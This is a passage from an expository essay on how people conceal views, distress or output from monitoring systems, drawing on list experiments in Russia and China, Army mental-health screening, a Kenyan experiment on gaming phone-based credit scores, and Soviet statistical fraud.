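The theory applies most easily to distress that people hide out of shame. If admitting to depression becomes less embarrassing as more neighbours admit to it, recorded distress can stay flat for years and then jump although nobody feels any worse. A city might mistake the jump for an epidemic. When people hide distress because they fear a compulsory visit, other people's honesty protects them less, except perhaps when the city has too few staff to visit everyone who admits to a problem.

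### A laboratory test

Nobody can observe thresholds directly outside a laboratory. Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, therefore paid people to have particular preferences. They put 288 students into 24 groups of 12 and had them choose between X and Y in 20 periods, then play the game again. Everyone started out preferring X. Members then came to prefer Y one at a time and never changed back. Each student knew only their own preference, but after every period they all learned how many had chosen each option.

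Students earned up to $9 for choosing the option they preferred. For choosing the other option, they earned up to $3 in half of the groups and up to $6.43 in the rest. The experimenters multiplied these maximums by the share of the group that had made the same choice. If a student preferred Y and everyone else chose X, the student would earn 75 cents by choosing Y. Choosing X would earn $3 in the first kind of group and $6.43 in the second, so the pressure to conform was stronger in the second.

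| | Weaker pressure | Stronger pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that went against the student's own preference | 9–11% | 24–31% |
| Average periods before a quarter of the group chose Y | 6.0–7.5 | 10.5–11.3 |
| Average periods from a quarter to the whole group | 4.0–4.5 | 1.0–2.0 |
| Groups that never switched | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The first figure in each range comes from groups where exactly one student changed preference per period, and the second from groups with a 75 percent chance of a change. In the two groups that never switched, members almost always chose X throughout both games. By the end of each game, all 12 members preferred Y, and each earned $6.43 a period when they could have earned $9.

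Stronger pressure made groups start switching later but switch faster once they started, as the theory predicts. The evidence for the faster switch is firmer than for the later start. Duffy and Lafky counted the two groups that never switched as starting in period 21, and without them the delay is no longer statistically significant in the groups where preferences changed by chance.

Among groups with equal numbers of converts, students did not wait longer when they were unsure how many others had changed their minds, although the researchers had expected them to. In a similar experiment, Smerdon and colleagues found that uncertainty helped a bad norm survive, so the effect of uncertainty remains unsettled. Neither experiment can show how much people hide in real life, because the only penalty for speaking out was a smaller payment.

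### How a list experiment works

In a list experiment, people say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones, so no individual answer is revealed. A team of political scientists used one in January 2015 to measure support for Vladimir Putin. They randomly split a national sample of about 1,600 Russians in half. One half saw the names of three politicians, and the other half saw the same three names plus Putin's. Both groups reported how many of the politicians they supported. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) revisits that experiment and reports newer ones.

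The first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. Because chance alone decided who saw which list, the difference must come from the extra name:

1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81

Indirect questioning put support for Putin at 81 percent, compared with 86 percent when interviewers asked about him directly. The 5-point gap could be due to chance, so in 2015 the team concluded that his popularity was mostly real.

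Protecting respondents in this way makes the estimate less precise. The 95 percent confidence interval is 85 to 88 percent for the direct figure and 70 to 91 percent for the list estimate, because people's varying opinions of the other three politicians add noise. The method also estimates how many people in a group are hiding something without identifying them, so it gives model builders no labels for individuals. The same is true of randomised response, which masks each answer with a chance device. The list method could still give Ruta's city a value for h, the share of distressed people who hide it, and show how far off the labels for a group are.

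The protection also fails when someone agrees with every item on the list or with none, because the total then reveals her answer to each item. Designers therefore combine items that few people would accept or reject together. For example, Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, asked people in China how many of these they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Items that an official could check, such as attending a match every week, offer less cover than matters of taste. Interviewers working face to face have also seen people count the items on their fingers.

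### Estimates from China

Three researchers at the University of Southern California ran two online surveys in China, in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people in each. They set quotas for age, gender, income and province based on the 2010 census. Every respondent answered direct questions and then list versions of them.

When asked directly in June, 94 percent of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, 91 percent agreed that the government worked for the people, and 86 percent said China's system of government was the best. In the list versions, estimated support was 65 to 70 percent for Xi, about 65 percent for the government and just over 50 percent for the system. The November results were similar.

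The researchers give the average overstatement as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another. Their rounded results for the three questions imply gaps of roughly 28, 27 and 36 points, which average about 30, so 28.5 is probably correct and 25.5 a mistake.

They also asked whether people would join a protest. In June, 64 percent said they would not, and when asked why, 8 percent of that group cited fear of the consequences and the rest cited support for government policy. In the list version, nearly 40 percent of respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. If the list version went to the whole sample, the comparable figure for the direct question is about 5 percent (8 percent of 64 percent), so the gap is slightly larger than 8 versus 40.

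The comparison between ethnic groups matters most for a monitoring system. When asked directly, respondents from the Han majority were less likely than minority respondents to say they supported Xi. In the list version, Han support was about 20 points higher than minority support. The researchers think minorities hide more because they face more repression. If they are right, a model trained on the direct answers would rank the groups in the wrong order, and an authority that used it to send help to the least satisfied group would choose the wrong one.

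Other surveys in China have found smaller gaps. Nicholson and Huang questioned 1,602 people online in 2018. Trust in the central government was 90.4 percent when people were asked directly and 76.7 percent by the list estimate, a gap of 13.7 points. The gap was 5.3 points for trust in local government and 22.6 points for support for abolishing the presidential term limit, which China had done only weeks before. Among those who took a side on that change, about 60 percent supported it when asked directly, compared with roughly 37 percent by the list estimate.

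Fear may not be the only reason for these gaps. Nicholson and Huang also measured self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to make a good impression. People who scored high on it overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, which points to a social norm of respect for authority. Well-off people overstated their trust in both levels of government, while people on low incomes did not, perhaps because people with more to lose are more careful.

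Estimates from Chinese studies vary widely. Tang's list experiment, part of a face-to-face national survey in 2012–13, found a gap of 4 points, while two later online studies found gaps of 25 and 28 points. Blair, Coppock and Moor pooled 21 studies from authoritarian states and found that people overstated their support for the regime by 14 points on average.

### The placebo test

All of these comparisons assume that a lower figure in the list version means people lied in the direct one. Frye and colleagues tested that assumption with placebo lists, which ask about someone respondents have no reason to fear, in this case Fidel Castro. Russians can like or dislike the former Cuban leader without consequences, so the direct and list figures for him should match.

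The list estimate of support for Castro was 9 points below the direct one in 2015 and 22 points below it in March 2021. In June 2021 the gap was 22 points for the dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and 12 for Pavel Grudinin, an entrepreneur who had run for president as the Communist candidate. The gaps for Putin in the 2020 and 2021 surveys ranged from 9 to 23 points. If fear explained those gaps, Russians would have to be about as afraid to say they did not support Castro.

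The alternative explanation is artificial deflation, in which people undercount more as the list gets longer, perhaps because they skim or lose track. This makes the extra item seem less popular than it is, no matter whom it names.

In June 2022, Frye and colleagues also tried lists of ordinary statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", to see whether lists of politicians were especially prone to this undercount. The undercount was worse with statements, with a gap of 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. The Chinese surveys of 2020 also used statements, and the main article on them reports no placebo list.

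If lying explained the whole gap between claimed and true support, each pair of figures would show what share of non-supporters hide their views. For example, if 86 percent of people claim to support someone and only 81 percent do, then 19 in every hundred are non-supporters, of whom 14 admit it and 5, or 26 percent, hide it.

| Survey | Direct | List | Gap | Non-supporters apparently hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
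| China 2020, Xi Jinping | 94% | 65–70% | 24–29 | 80–83% |
| China 2018, central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 | 59% |
| China 2018, local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 | 16% |
| Russia, January 2015, Putin | 86% | 81% | 5 | 26% |
| Russia, June 2022, Putin (list of leaders) | 84% | 63% | 21 | 57% |
| Russia, March 2021, Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 | 33% |
| Russia, June 2021, Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 | 36% |

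Taken literally, the last two rows would mean that a third of Russians who do not care for Castro or Brezhnev are afraid to admit it.

The researchers think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some dishonesty in the direct answers. Their evidence on the opposition leader Alexei Navalny complicates this a little. Shortly after his arrest in 2021, his support was 20 to 22 percent in direct questions and 15 to 23 percent in list experiments. If those list experiments also undercounted, his real support was higher than either figure, and some of his supporters were hiding their views.

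### How much of the gap survives

The Chinese average of 28.5 points falls to about 20 when the Russian placebo gap for Castro in 2015 is subtracted, and to zero when the gap for the 2022 statement list is used instead. Neither result is an estimate for China. The undercount varied widely even within Russia, where the same team ran every survey, and people in an online panel in China may behave differently from Russians talking to an interviewer.

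Nicholson and Huang's survey allows a rough check for undercounting. Its questions about central and local government used the same control list, so an undercount should affect both about equally. If undercounting explained the whole 5.3-point gap for local government, about 8 of the 13.7 points for the central government would remain. But the estimates are too noisy to rely on heavily. The confidence interval for trust in local government runs from below 50 percent to above the estimate of 67, so the 8 points could easily be chance.

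The result on fear of protest is more robust, because undercounting lowers list estimates and this one rose, from 8 percent to nearly 40. Careless answers could raise it, since people who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four, which looks like 50 percent agreement. But about three-quarters of the sample would have had to answer at random to lift 8 percent to 40, and the results hardly changed when the researchers left out inattentive respondents. Undercounting is also unlikely to explain Blair, Coppock and Moor's finding that people also understate their opposition, because it would have lowered the list estimates there too.

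The lists may also overstate support, because people who suspect that someone is watching their screen may shade their answers even on a list. The Californian team saw a hint of this. Support was highest on the list that named Xi and lowest on the one that mentioned only the system of government, so they treat their figures as upper limits on real support. But undercounting would make the same figures too low, and without a placebo nobody can tell which error is larger. A fair number of Chinese respondents probably hide criticism when asked directly, but the 28.5 points are not a reliable measure of how many.

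Measuring reaction times instead of asking questions would not necessarily help. Some researchers time how quickly people pair the word "government" with pleasant or unpleasant words, because they think a fast response is hard to fake. The Californian team objects that such a test runs on a computer and offers no anonymity. A quick pairing with a pleasant word might also reflect a habit of self-protection, which can become automatic after years of practice. The same habit shapes what people write online, and therefore the text AI models learn from.

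### Named and anonymous mental-health screening

The US Army screens soldiers for mental-health problems when they return from deployment. The form, the Post-Deployment Health Assessment, includes the soldier's name, and a worrying answer can lead to a referral. Because the answers have consequences for the person who gives them, the form is much closer to Ruta's phone call than a question about a president is.

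Warner and colleagues (2011) compared that form with an anonymous survey. They studied an infantry brigade in which 3,502 soldiers went through the routine screening in 2008. The researchers invited 2,500 of them to fill in an anonymous questionnaire at the same time, and 1,712 did. Both forms used the same short sets of questions on depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts. Soldiers did not have to count items on a list, so the undercounting found in list experiments could not occur.

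Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often on the anonymous form as on the named one. If the anonymous answers are close to the truth, between half and three-quarters of the soldiers with these problems hid them on the named form. That is well above the one-quarter share at which a whole group in Ruta's city fell below the threshold for a visit.

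The two samples were not identical, and soldiers with problems may have been more likely to fill in the anonymous form. Assuming the 2,500 invited soldiers were typical of the brigade, even if all 788 who did not take part were perfectly well, the anonymous rates would shrink by about a third and still be 1.4 to 2.7 times the rates on the named form. A short questionnaire is not a diagnosis, and some soldiers may have exaggerated on the anonymous form, but it would take a lot of exaggeration to produce a difference this large.

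Among soldiers whose anonymous answers indicated depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, 20.3 percent said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the routine form. Far more seem to have hidden something. Some may not have thought it dishonest to answer "no" for convenience. A soldier who has just come home and wants to see his family has a reason to avoid another appointment, even if he feels no shame and doesn't fear for his career.

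Soldiers were also two to four times as likely to express interest in receiving care when they answered anonymously. Some of them probably wanted treatment but were wary of the record, or of whoever might read it. A model trained on the named forms would have learned to classify soldiers like these as healthy and not wanting help.

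## Field experiments: people gaming real scoring rules

The US Army's named form and the anonymous survey differed in who could trace the answers. Nobody changed the rule that turned an answer into a referral, so the comparison cannot show how soldiers would have responded to a better-designed rule. To learn that, researchers have to set a rule themselves, tell people about it and watch what they do. A team of economists did this in Kenya, with money as the reward. In this section, welfare means people's material circumstances and the payments that depend on them, and nearly all the gaming is meant to obtain a benefit.

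### A phone app that paid people to look rich

Many Kenyans borrow from apps that turn their phone records into a credit score. At the time of the experiment, about 27 percent of adults had such a loan outstanding. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app to imitate these lenders. Financial regulations kept them from making real loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about each person.

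The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a behavioural research organisation in Nairobi, and signed up 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. The app ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features, including the timing of calls and texts, the apps people used, their battery level and their location. Every Wednesday, participants received a new "challenge", and a week later the researchers paid them by mobile money.

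In control weeks, participants earned the same amount however they used their phones, so the researchers could record each person's natural behaviour. In other weeks, the researchers offered money for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. They randomly assigned the behaviour and the rate, and a few people lost money for each call or text. The researchers could then estimate the manipulation cost of each behaviour by comparing phone use between people with different offers.

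The challenges in the last weeks of the experiment, from November 2019 to January 2020, came closest to a real scoring system. One offered up to 1,000 shillings, or $10, if the app classified the participant as a high earner. Others rewarded people for using their phones like someone who was married, good with technology or intelligent, with intelligence defined as scoring above the median on a test of visual puzzles. The researchers had collected the true answers when people enrolled or during their first week, before anyone had a reason to fake them.

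These participants earned more by looking rich, as a borrower would, whereas a benefits applicant would want to look poor. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but people need to change different behaviours.

### Which behaviours people changed

The researchers assumed that the effort of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. Shifting a behaviour by d actions a week costs c × d² / 2 cents, where c is the manipulation cost for that behaviour. They estimate that sending ten extra texts in a week costs a person about 2 cents in effort and money, while making ten extra calls costs 24 cents. The last column below shows how far a typical person would shift each behaviour for a reward of 1 cent per action.

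| Behaviour | Estimated manipulation cost | Extra actions per week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Days of WhatsApp use | 35 | 0.03 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | almost none |

Texts were easier to change than calls, probably because they are cheaper. People could increase the calls they made more easily than the calls they received, because the latter depend on someone else. Averages and measures of variation were harder to change than simple counts. The highest estimated cost, 184 billion, was for changing the share of time spent within half a kilometre of the Busara office. The estimation method pushes a cost towards infinity when there is no clear response in the data, so this figure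 means only that the researchers saw little sign of people changing that behaviour.

Even the smaller figures are imprecise. The paper reports the reward's direct effect on five behaviours, none of which is statistically significant on its own. For texts sent, the estimate is 25 extra texts for each cent of reward, with a standard error of 16. Across all the rewarded behaviours together, the effects are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), so people clearly responded to the money. The ranking of behaviours is plausible, but an agency that copied individual numbers from the table would be relying on rough estimates.

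Rewards also had side effects. When the researchers paid people for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring and hang up. The input to a model that used only the number of texts would therefore have changed, even though these participants were not paid to text.

People also differed in their ability to game. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9 percent easier to change their behaviour, but most of the variation could not be explained by observable traits like this. For the same reward, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability would change their behaviour about twice as much as someone at the 10th. In Frankel and Kartik's theory, these differences in gaming ability are what make behaviour less informative.

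### Building the gaming into the rule

With one feature x, a label y, a weight β and a constant α, an ordinary regression minimises the average of

(y − α − βx)²

The strategy-robust estimator that Björkegren and colleagues developed minimises the error that will remain after people have responded. It starts with each person's natural behaviour, which the researchers took from the control weeks. For any candidate weight, it then predicts how far each person would shift, using the weight, the manipulation cost and the person's gaming ability g. The quantity to minimise becomes the average of

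(y − α − β(x + gβ/c))²

A computer searches for the weights that minimize this. Nobody knows each person's g, so the program tries ten values per person, drawn from the estimated distribution of gaming ability, and averages the results. The agency can then apply these weights to new people without knowing their gaming ability.

Reducing the weight helps so much because it appears twice in the gaming term. Suppose two people have the same income and naturally send the same number of texts, but one has twice the gaming ability of the other. If each text counts for 0.4 cents and the manipulation cost is 0.035, the person with less gaming ability shifts by about 11 texts and the other by 23, so their payments differ by 4.6 cents. Halving the weight halves the influence of the feature's useful information on the score, but it cuts the payment gap by three-quarters, to 1.1 cents.

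The standard rules in the experiment used LASSO, a form of regression with a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. The penalty drops weak predictors and keeps the model from fitting noise in a small sample, but it does not account for how easily people can change each feature. In one simulation, the better of two predictors was also eight times easier to manipulate, and increasing the LASSO penalty eliminated the harder-to-manipulate predictor first. Björkegren and colleagues also used this penalty to limit their robust rules to three features, so the two approaches differed mainly in whether they accounted for gaming.

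A second simulation shows how much this can matter in a bad case. One of three features is both by far the best predictor and the easiest to change, and a randomly chosen half of the simulated people can change their features ten times as easily as the rest.

| Rule | Squared error on the data used to fit it | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.25 | 4,198 |
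| After one retraining | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| After two retrainings | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| After 1,000 retrainings | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Strategy-robust rule | 7.27 | 6.86 |

Judging by the simulation's settings, giving everybody the same score would have produced an error of about 10. Ordinary regression does hundreds of times worse because people who are good at gaming the rule raise their scores by about 90 points and those who are bad at it by about 9, while the correct scores usually differ by only a few points. An analyst who checked only the first column would still choose ordinary regression every time. Retraining alternates between two kinds of bad rule, as in the unstable example in the theory section.

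The robust rule allows for gaming and is much safer, but it cannot recover the information that gaming has hidden. Its error of 6.86 is not far below 10, so it recovers only about a third of the information in the features.

The changes to the real rules in Kenya were subtler. The standard income rule added 0.63 cents for each call a person made, subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The robust rule reduced the weight on calls slightly, to 0.54 cents, and the weight on outgoing texts much more, to 0.11 cents. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which people found somewhat harder to change.

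### Secret rules and published rules

In the final weeks, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a standard rule or a robust one, and randomly chose who could see the rule. Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess and how much they could earn. Others also saw the formula in plain language and had a calculator with sliders that showed how each behaviour would affect their pay. Focus groups had struggled with decimals, so the formula gave amounts such as 5 shillings for every 10 calls.

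Error here means the typical gap between what people received and what the researchers would have paid them if they had used the person's true characteristics. (Technically, it is the root mean squared error.) These figures combine eight target characteristics:

| | Standard rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reward for gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
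| In use, published | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Forecast for published rules | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Publishing the standard rules raised their error by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 points). If an authority published its rules and also switched to robust ones, its error would rise by 9.3 percent (standard error 4.2 points). The researchers call the increase in error from publishing the "performance cost of transparency", and the robust rules cut it by 59 percent.

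Both percentages are measured against the $3.78 error of the secret standard rules. That is the right baseline for an agency that now uses a secret standard rule and is considering switching to a robust rule and publishing it at the same time. For an agency that already uses a secret robust rule, the baseline is $3.71, and publishing the rule would raise the error by 11 percent.

The estimates changed little between drafts. An early draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), also reported 23 percent for the standard rules and about 8 percent for the robust ones. The final paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2026 (listed on EconPapers). Its online appendix, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), has the same dollar errors as the October 2025 version, so the figures of 23 and 9.3 percent are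 unchanged.

One check in that appendix casts some doubt on the 23 percent. It leaves out participants who had earlier been paid to change one of the behaviours in the rule they now faced, since they might have had practice. Published robust rules still beat published standard ones, by 12 percent. But the error of the secret standard rules rises to $5.12, more than the $4.68 for the published ones, so publication seems to have helped in this sample. The $5.12 has a standard error of 45 cents, so the reversal could easily be noise. Even so, the evidence that robust rules do better under publication is stronger than the evidence for exactly how much publishing a standard rule increases its error.

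The 23 percent may also be higher than an average agency would see. The researchers chose which characteristics to target partly by whether the standard and robust approaches produced clearly different rules. They had not listed this criterion in their original plan, and they acknowledge that it tends to favour targets that are sensitive to gaming. This is reasonable for a stress test, but the eight targets are not a random sample of what an agency might want to predict.

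People gamed the published standard rules much less than the model had forecast. It predicted that the error would more than double, but the actual increase was about a fifth of the predicted increase. For the robust rules, the forecast was only 11 cents too low. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and that an authority may not need to measure manipulation costs exactly. Variation in people's ability to game the rules mattered more. When the researchers removed it from the model, its forecasts ranked the published rules no better than forecasts that assumed no gaming.

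The income challenge shows why the gaming was modest. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the differences in income, so the weights were small. Under the published standard rule, someone who sent 100 fewer texts in a week would have earned about 40 cents more. Publishing that rule raised its error by 3.5 percent, well within the range of chance, and the robust rule's advantage of 19 cents was not significant either (p = 0.495). Ignoring phone use and paying everyone the average would have raised the error by little more than 1 percent. An agency might do best to leave out a feature this weak.

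### What people did when they could not see the rule

Participants who faced a secret rule often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Across all the targets, only 38.5 percent of the measured changes in their behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with about three-quarters when the rule was published. Participants who wanted to look like high earners without seeing the formula made slightly fewer calls and sent slightly more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, but neither change was statistically significant.

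Secrecy therefore protected the standard rules fairly well, at least for a few weeks, with the rules' error 12 cents higher than in the control weeks. Participants had little chance to learn from one another or from their own mistakes, because the targets changed and anyone who had seen a formula never received a secret challenge for the same target.

A lender's customers have more time to work out its algorithm than participants in an experiment do. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, worked out the algorithm, and then took $30,000 from the firm in a single day. A monitoring agency that relied on keeping its algorithm secret could likewise see little gaming for a long time and then a lot at once.

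The researchers also used their cost estimates to simulate repeated retraining. For the income and intelligence targets, retraining the standard rules about four times brought them close to the robust ones, but further retraining made them worse. The decline was small for income, while the intelligence rule eventually did worse than one that had never been retrained. The researchers tried a simpler option, excluding the most manipulable features. This made the rules harder to game but discarded useful information, and in some cases it left LASSO with no feature worth including.

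### A question about televisions

The Kenyan participants had to change what they did because the app recorded their behaviour automatically, whereas a household filling in a poverty census can just give a different answer. Björkegren and colleagues describe an experiment in Indonesia by Banerjee and colleagues on the effect of including a question about flat-screen televisions in a census used for targeting aid. In a later survey, people under-reported their ownership by 16 percent to look less wealthy.

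Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless called their 2018 paper *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*. A proxy means test can distort both what people say they own and what they buy. A family that hides its television from a surveyor still has the television, so the lie makes the data wrong without lowering the family's standard of living. A family that goes without a television to stay eligible is worse off, though the data correctly show that it has none. Going without is a far greater sacrifice than lying, so it should be rarer.

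An error of 16 percent also does limited damage to the data. Suppose that 40 of every 100 households own a flat-screen television and 16 percent of the owners deny it. About 66 households then report having none, including about 6 that are hiding one. Reporting no television is still a fairly good sign of poverty, because about nine in ten of the households that do so are telling the truth. If three-quarters of the owners lied, a share like the highest estimate for the soldiers, only two in three would be.

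The comparison with the soldiers has limits. A visiting surveyor may see a television, but nobody can see a suicidal thought. A proxy means test also combines many facts about a household, so hiding one possession usually gains little. Kenya's health insurer asks about 43 such facts, and a household that understated all of them would change its score much more than one that lied only about a television.

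### From earning money to avoiding a visit

The people in the Kenyan experiment wanted to earn money, and the researchers had in effect invited them to game the score, with no punishment for doing so. Ruta has to deceive an official and risks being caught. That risk could make people in her position hide less than the Kenyan results suggest, but they also want to avoid a compulsory visit far more than the Kenyan participants wanted to earn 40 cents. The 23 percent is therefore not an upper limit. In the model behind the estimator, people shift their behaviour in proportion to the stakes, so they would shift ten times as far if each point of the score were worth ten times as much.

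Payments in Kenya also rose smoothly with the score, so everybody had a small reason to change their behaviour, whereas a score threshold for a visit concentrates the incentive on people near the cut-off.

The experiment includes a little evidence on how people respond to losses. Some participants started the week with a fixed sum and lost 3 shillings for every call they received during working hours. If people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, as Lv and colleagues assume, these participants should have responded strongly, but they seem to have responded less than people who could earn money. The researchers made few such offers, though, and participants always kept at least 50 shillings, so some may have had nothing left to lose. Participants also could not cut their calls below zero. People might still respond more strongly to a loss as serious as a forced visit.

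The incentive to withdraw was also reversed. Participants had to accept each week's challenge and upload their data to be paid, so anyone who stopped taking part lost money. In the last week of December 2019, 984 participants were still active. A person who fears intervention, by contrast, gains by leaving the data. The analysis covers only the weeks in which participants both accepted the challenge and uploaded their data, and a manipulation cost estimated from people who stay can't show how many others will leave.

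The ranking of features may carry over better than the percentages. An agency trying to detect distress could give more weight to patterns that are hard to change, such as average call length, and less to simple counts. But the estimates of difficulty come from people who had a week to respond to a small reward. A frightened person could spend months learning new habits or leave the phone at home. Answers to questions asked by phone fit the model even less well, because a big lie takes little more effort than a small one.

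An agency would also struggle to collect the data the estimator needs. The Kenyan team had labels that nobody had reason to falsify, records of natural behaviour from weeks without incentives, and rewards that varied at random. Björkegren and colleagues offer a version of the method for systems already in use, where people may have been gaming the rule for years. It can estimate people's natural behaviour and their manipulation costs together, but it still needs random variation in the rule and a trustworthy label. For Ruta's city, that would mean randomly changing how much an answer about sleep counts towards a compulsory visit, which few ethics committees would approve.

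Asking people how others would behave is a cheaper substitute for an experiment. The team put hypothetical questions to 13 experts and 158 online workers. One worker pointed out that a person paid by the second could ring a friend and leave the line open all day. The respondents were poor at judging which behaviours were easy to change, and their estimates correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, an income rule based on their guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the experimental costs made possible, but the guesses brought no improvement for intelligence. A city could ask residents similar questions about hiding distress, and doing so would threaten no one, but the answers would be only a rough guide to which features to distrust.

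The Kenyan team's enrolment survey measured distress with the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression screen. The researchers listed the resulting categories among the characteristics they might ask the app to predict, but included none of them in the eight they used. Even if they had, paying participants to look depressed or to look well would not have reproduced the fear of what an official might do with the answer.

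## The historical record: Soviet and Chinese statistics

People in the Soviet Union and Communist China had good reason to fear how officials might use their answers. The officials were afraid too, because their superiors judged them by the figures they reported. Both states monitored their populations without computers for decades, and historians can now compare many of the reports with archives, later censuses and school records. In this section, welfare means how a population is living, especially whether it has enough to eat and how many people are born and die. Managers and officials falsified more of this record than citizens did. The closest parallel to Ruta's case, in which a household misreports to keep the state away, is Chinese families hiding children under the one-child policy.

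### Soviet managers and the plan

Soviet planners set output quotas for factories and farms. A factory director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50 percent of his basic salary, and repeated failure could permanently damage his career. Getting from 99 to 100 percent of the quota therefore mattered far more to him than getting from 90 to 99, just as a small change matters most to someone near a score threshold.

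Exceeding a quota was also risky, because planners tended to raise the next one. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Suppose a factory has a monthly quota of 100 and can make 120. If it delivers 120, the director looks good once, but he may then face a quota of 120 every month and miss it the first time a steel shipment is late. If he delivers 100 and hides the extra capacity, he has some in reserve for such delays.

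Managers therefore had a reason to understate what they could produce and, when things went wrong, to overstate what they had produced. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew part of its crop on undeclared land, and a textile factory near Vladimir ran more machines than its plan allowed. Hiding capacity this way is a kind of avoidance, because planners would have used any reserve they found.

Russians called the overstated part of a report *pripiski*, or "add-ons". *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) examines summaries of 59 trials from a crackdown in 1946–47 and 88 proven cases from the files of the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members between 1943 and 1962. Where the records give the size of the fraud, it averaged 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases. In the 16 party files that also give the manager's claimed result,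 the lowest claim was 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9 percent. Although these managers were already inventing part of their output, most claimed almost exactly the quota, as one would expect from the ratchet.

Few Soviet managers could overstate their output alone. A customer waiting for the goods would notice they had not arrived, so the manager needed the customer's help, and often the local party's. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Chelyabinsk told Moscow that it had met its plan for the month, although it did not finish the work until 15 September. By the end of September it was 44 percent short of that month's quota. The regional party secretary knew, and told the director to catch up by 5 October. The factory reported 100.3 percent of the quota on 2 October but did not finish the work until 15 October. The scheme probably came to light because the factory won third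 prize in a national competition and its workers grumbled that they had not earned it.

In the countryside, the reported goods sometimes did not exist. In November 1960, officials in Ovruch, a district in Ukraine, had a state purchasing office pay local farms 680,000 roubles for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms would supposedly store until spring. In spring the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they bought them back on paper at the retail price, for 1.4 million roubles. The farms had met their delivery plan and the purchasing office had met its trading plan, but the farms had lost 720,000 roubles and workers in eastern Ukraine did not get the potatoes.

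### What planners could still find out

Falsifying one figure tends to affect others. After a paper sale like the one in Ovruch, the shops' figures looked healthy, but the farms' accounts got worse and city households had money they could not spend. Planners could have compared these figures. They also had separate agencies for statistics, party discipline and police work, and a steady supply of informers. Customers and tenants also complained. In Chelyabinsk, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished when they lacked floors, plaster, water or heating, and in some cases roofs. The residents' complaints turned this into a public scandal.

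Superiors often preferred not to act on what they learned. Four in five of the party cases ended in a transfer or something milder, and the penalties were unrelated to the size of the fraud. Harrison suggests that experienced managers were hard to replace, and that punishing them for missing an impossible plan would have meant admitting that the plan was impossible. Regional leaders also had their own reputations to protect. In 1961 the control commission apologised for failing to pass on warnings about agricultural fraud to the party's central committee.

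Nikita Khrushchev wanted the Soviet Union to match American meat consumption by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in the province of Riazan, promised spectacular increases, and officials in other regions copied him. They slaughtered breeding stock and horses, counted the same meat several times as it moved between provinces, and reported future deliveries as already made. The scheme collapsed in a national scandal when the meat failed to reach consumers, and Larionov shot himself.

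Harrison points out that an honest attempt to meet Khrushchev's target would have done more harm than lying did, because it would have killed even more animals and left less meat for later years. A false report can protect people from a bad intervention, as Ruta hoped her answers would.

Outside economists wanted to know how much all this distorted the growth figures. In 1956 Alec Nove proposed what became known as the law of equal cheating, which holds that if managers pad their reports by the same proportion every year, reported output is too high but its growth rate is right. Suppose real output rises from 100 to 110. With 5 percent padding in both years, reported output rises from 105 to 115.5, which is still 10 percent growth. If padding rises from 5 to 10 percent, reported output rises from 105 to 121, or about 15 percent.

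The party files suggest that cheating varied from year to year. Cases peaked during the war, again in Stalin's last full year in power, and most sharply in 1960, and the frauds were larger in years with more cases. Harrison concludes that the long-run growth figures are probably sound but that figures for single years may be badly wrong. By the same reasoning, a constant rate of hiding in the hypothetical city would not distort the trend in distress. The evidence for the peaks is thin, though, because the files hold fewer than five cases a year from a country with tens of thousands of enterprises, and they include only people who were caught. Harrison believes that small frauds were vastly more common than the files show.

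### The census of 1937

The Soviet census of January 1937 gave ordinary people their own chance to mislead the state, because it questioned them directly. It asked everyone aged 16 or over about their religion. *Believers' Responses to the 1937 and 1939 Soviet Censuses* cites historians who say Stalin himself wanted the question. The state was persecuting the churches at the time, and people had to answer a census taker in person. The form's list of social groups put clergy with "non-labour elements", whereas the 1926 census had put them with the professions.

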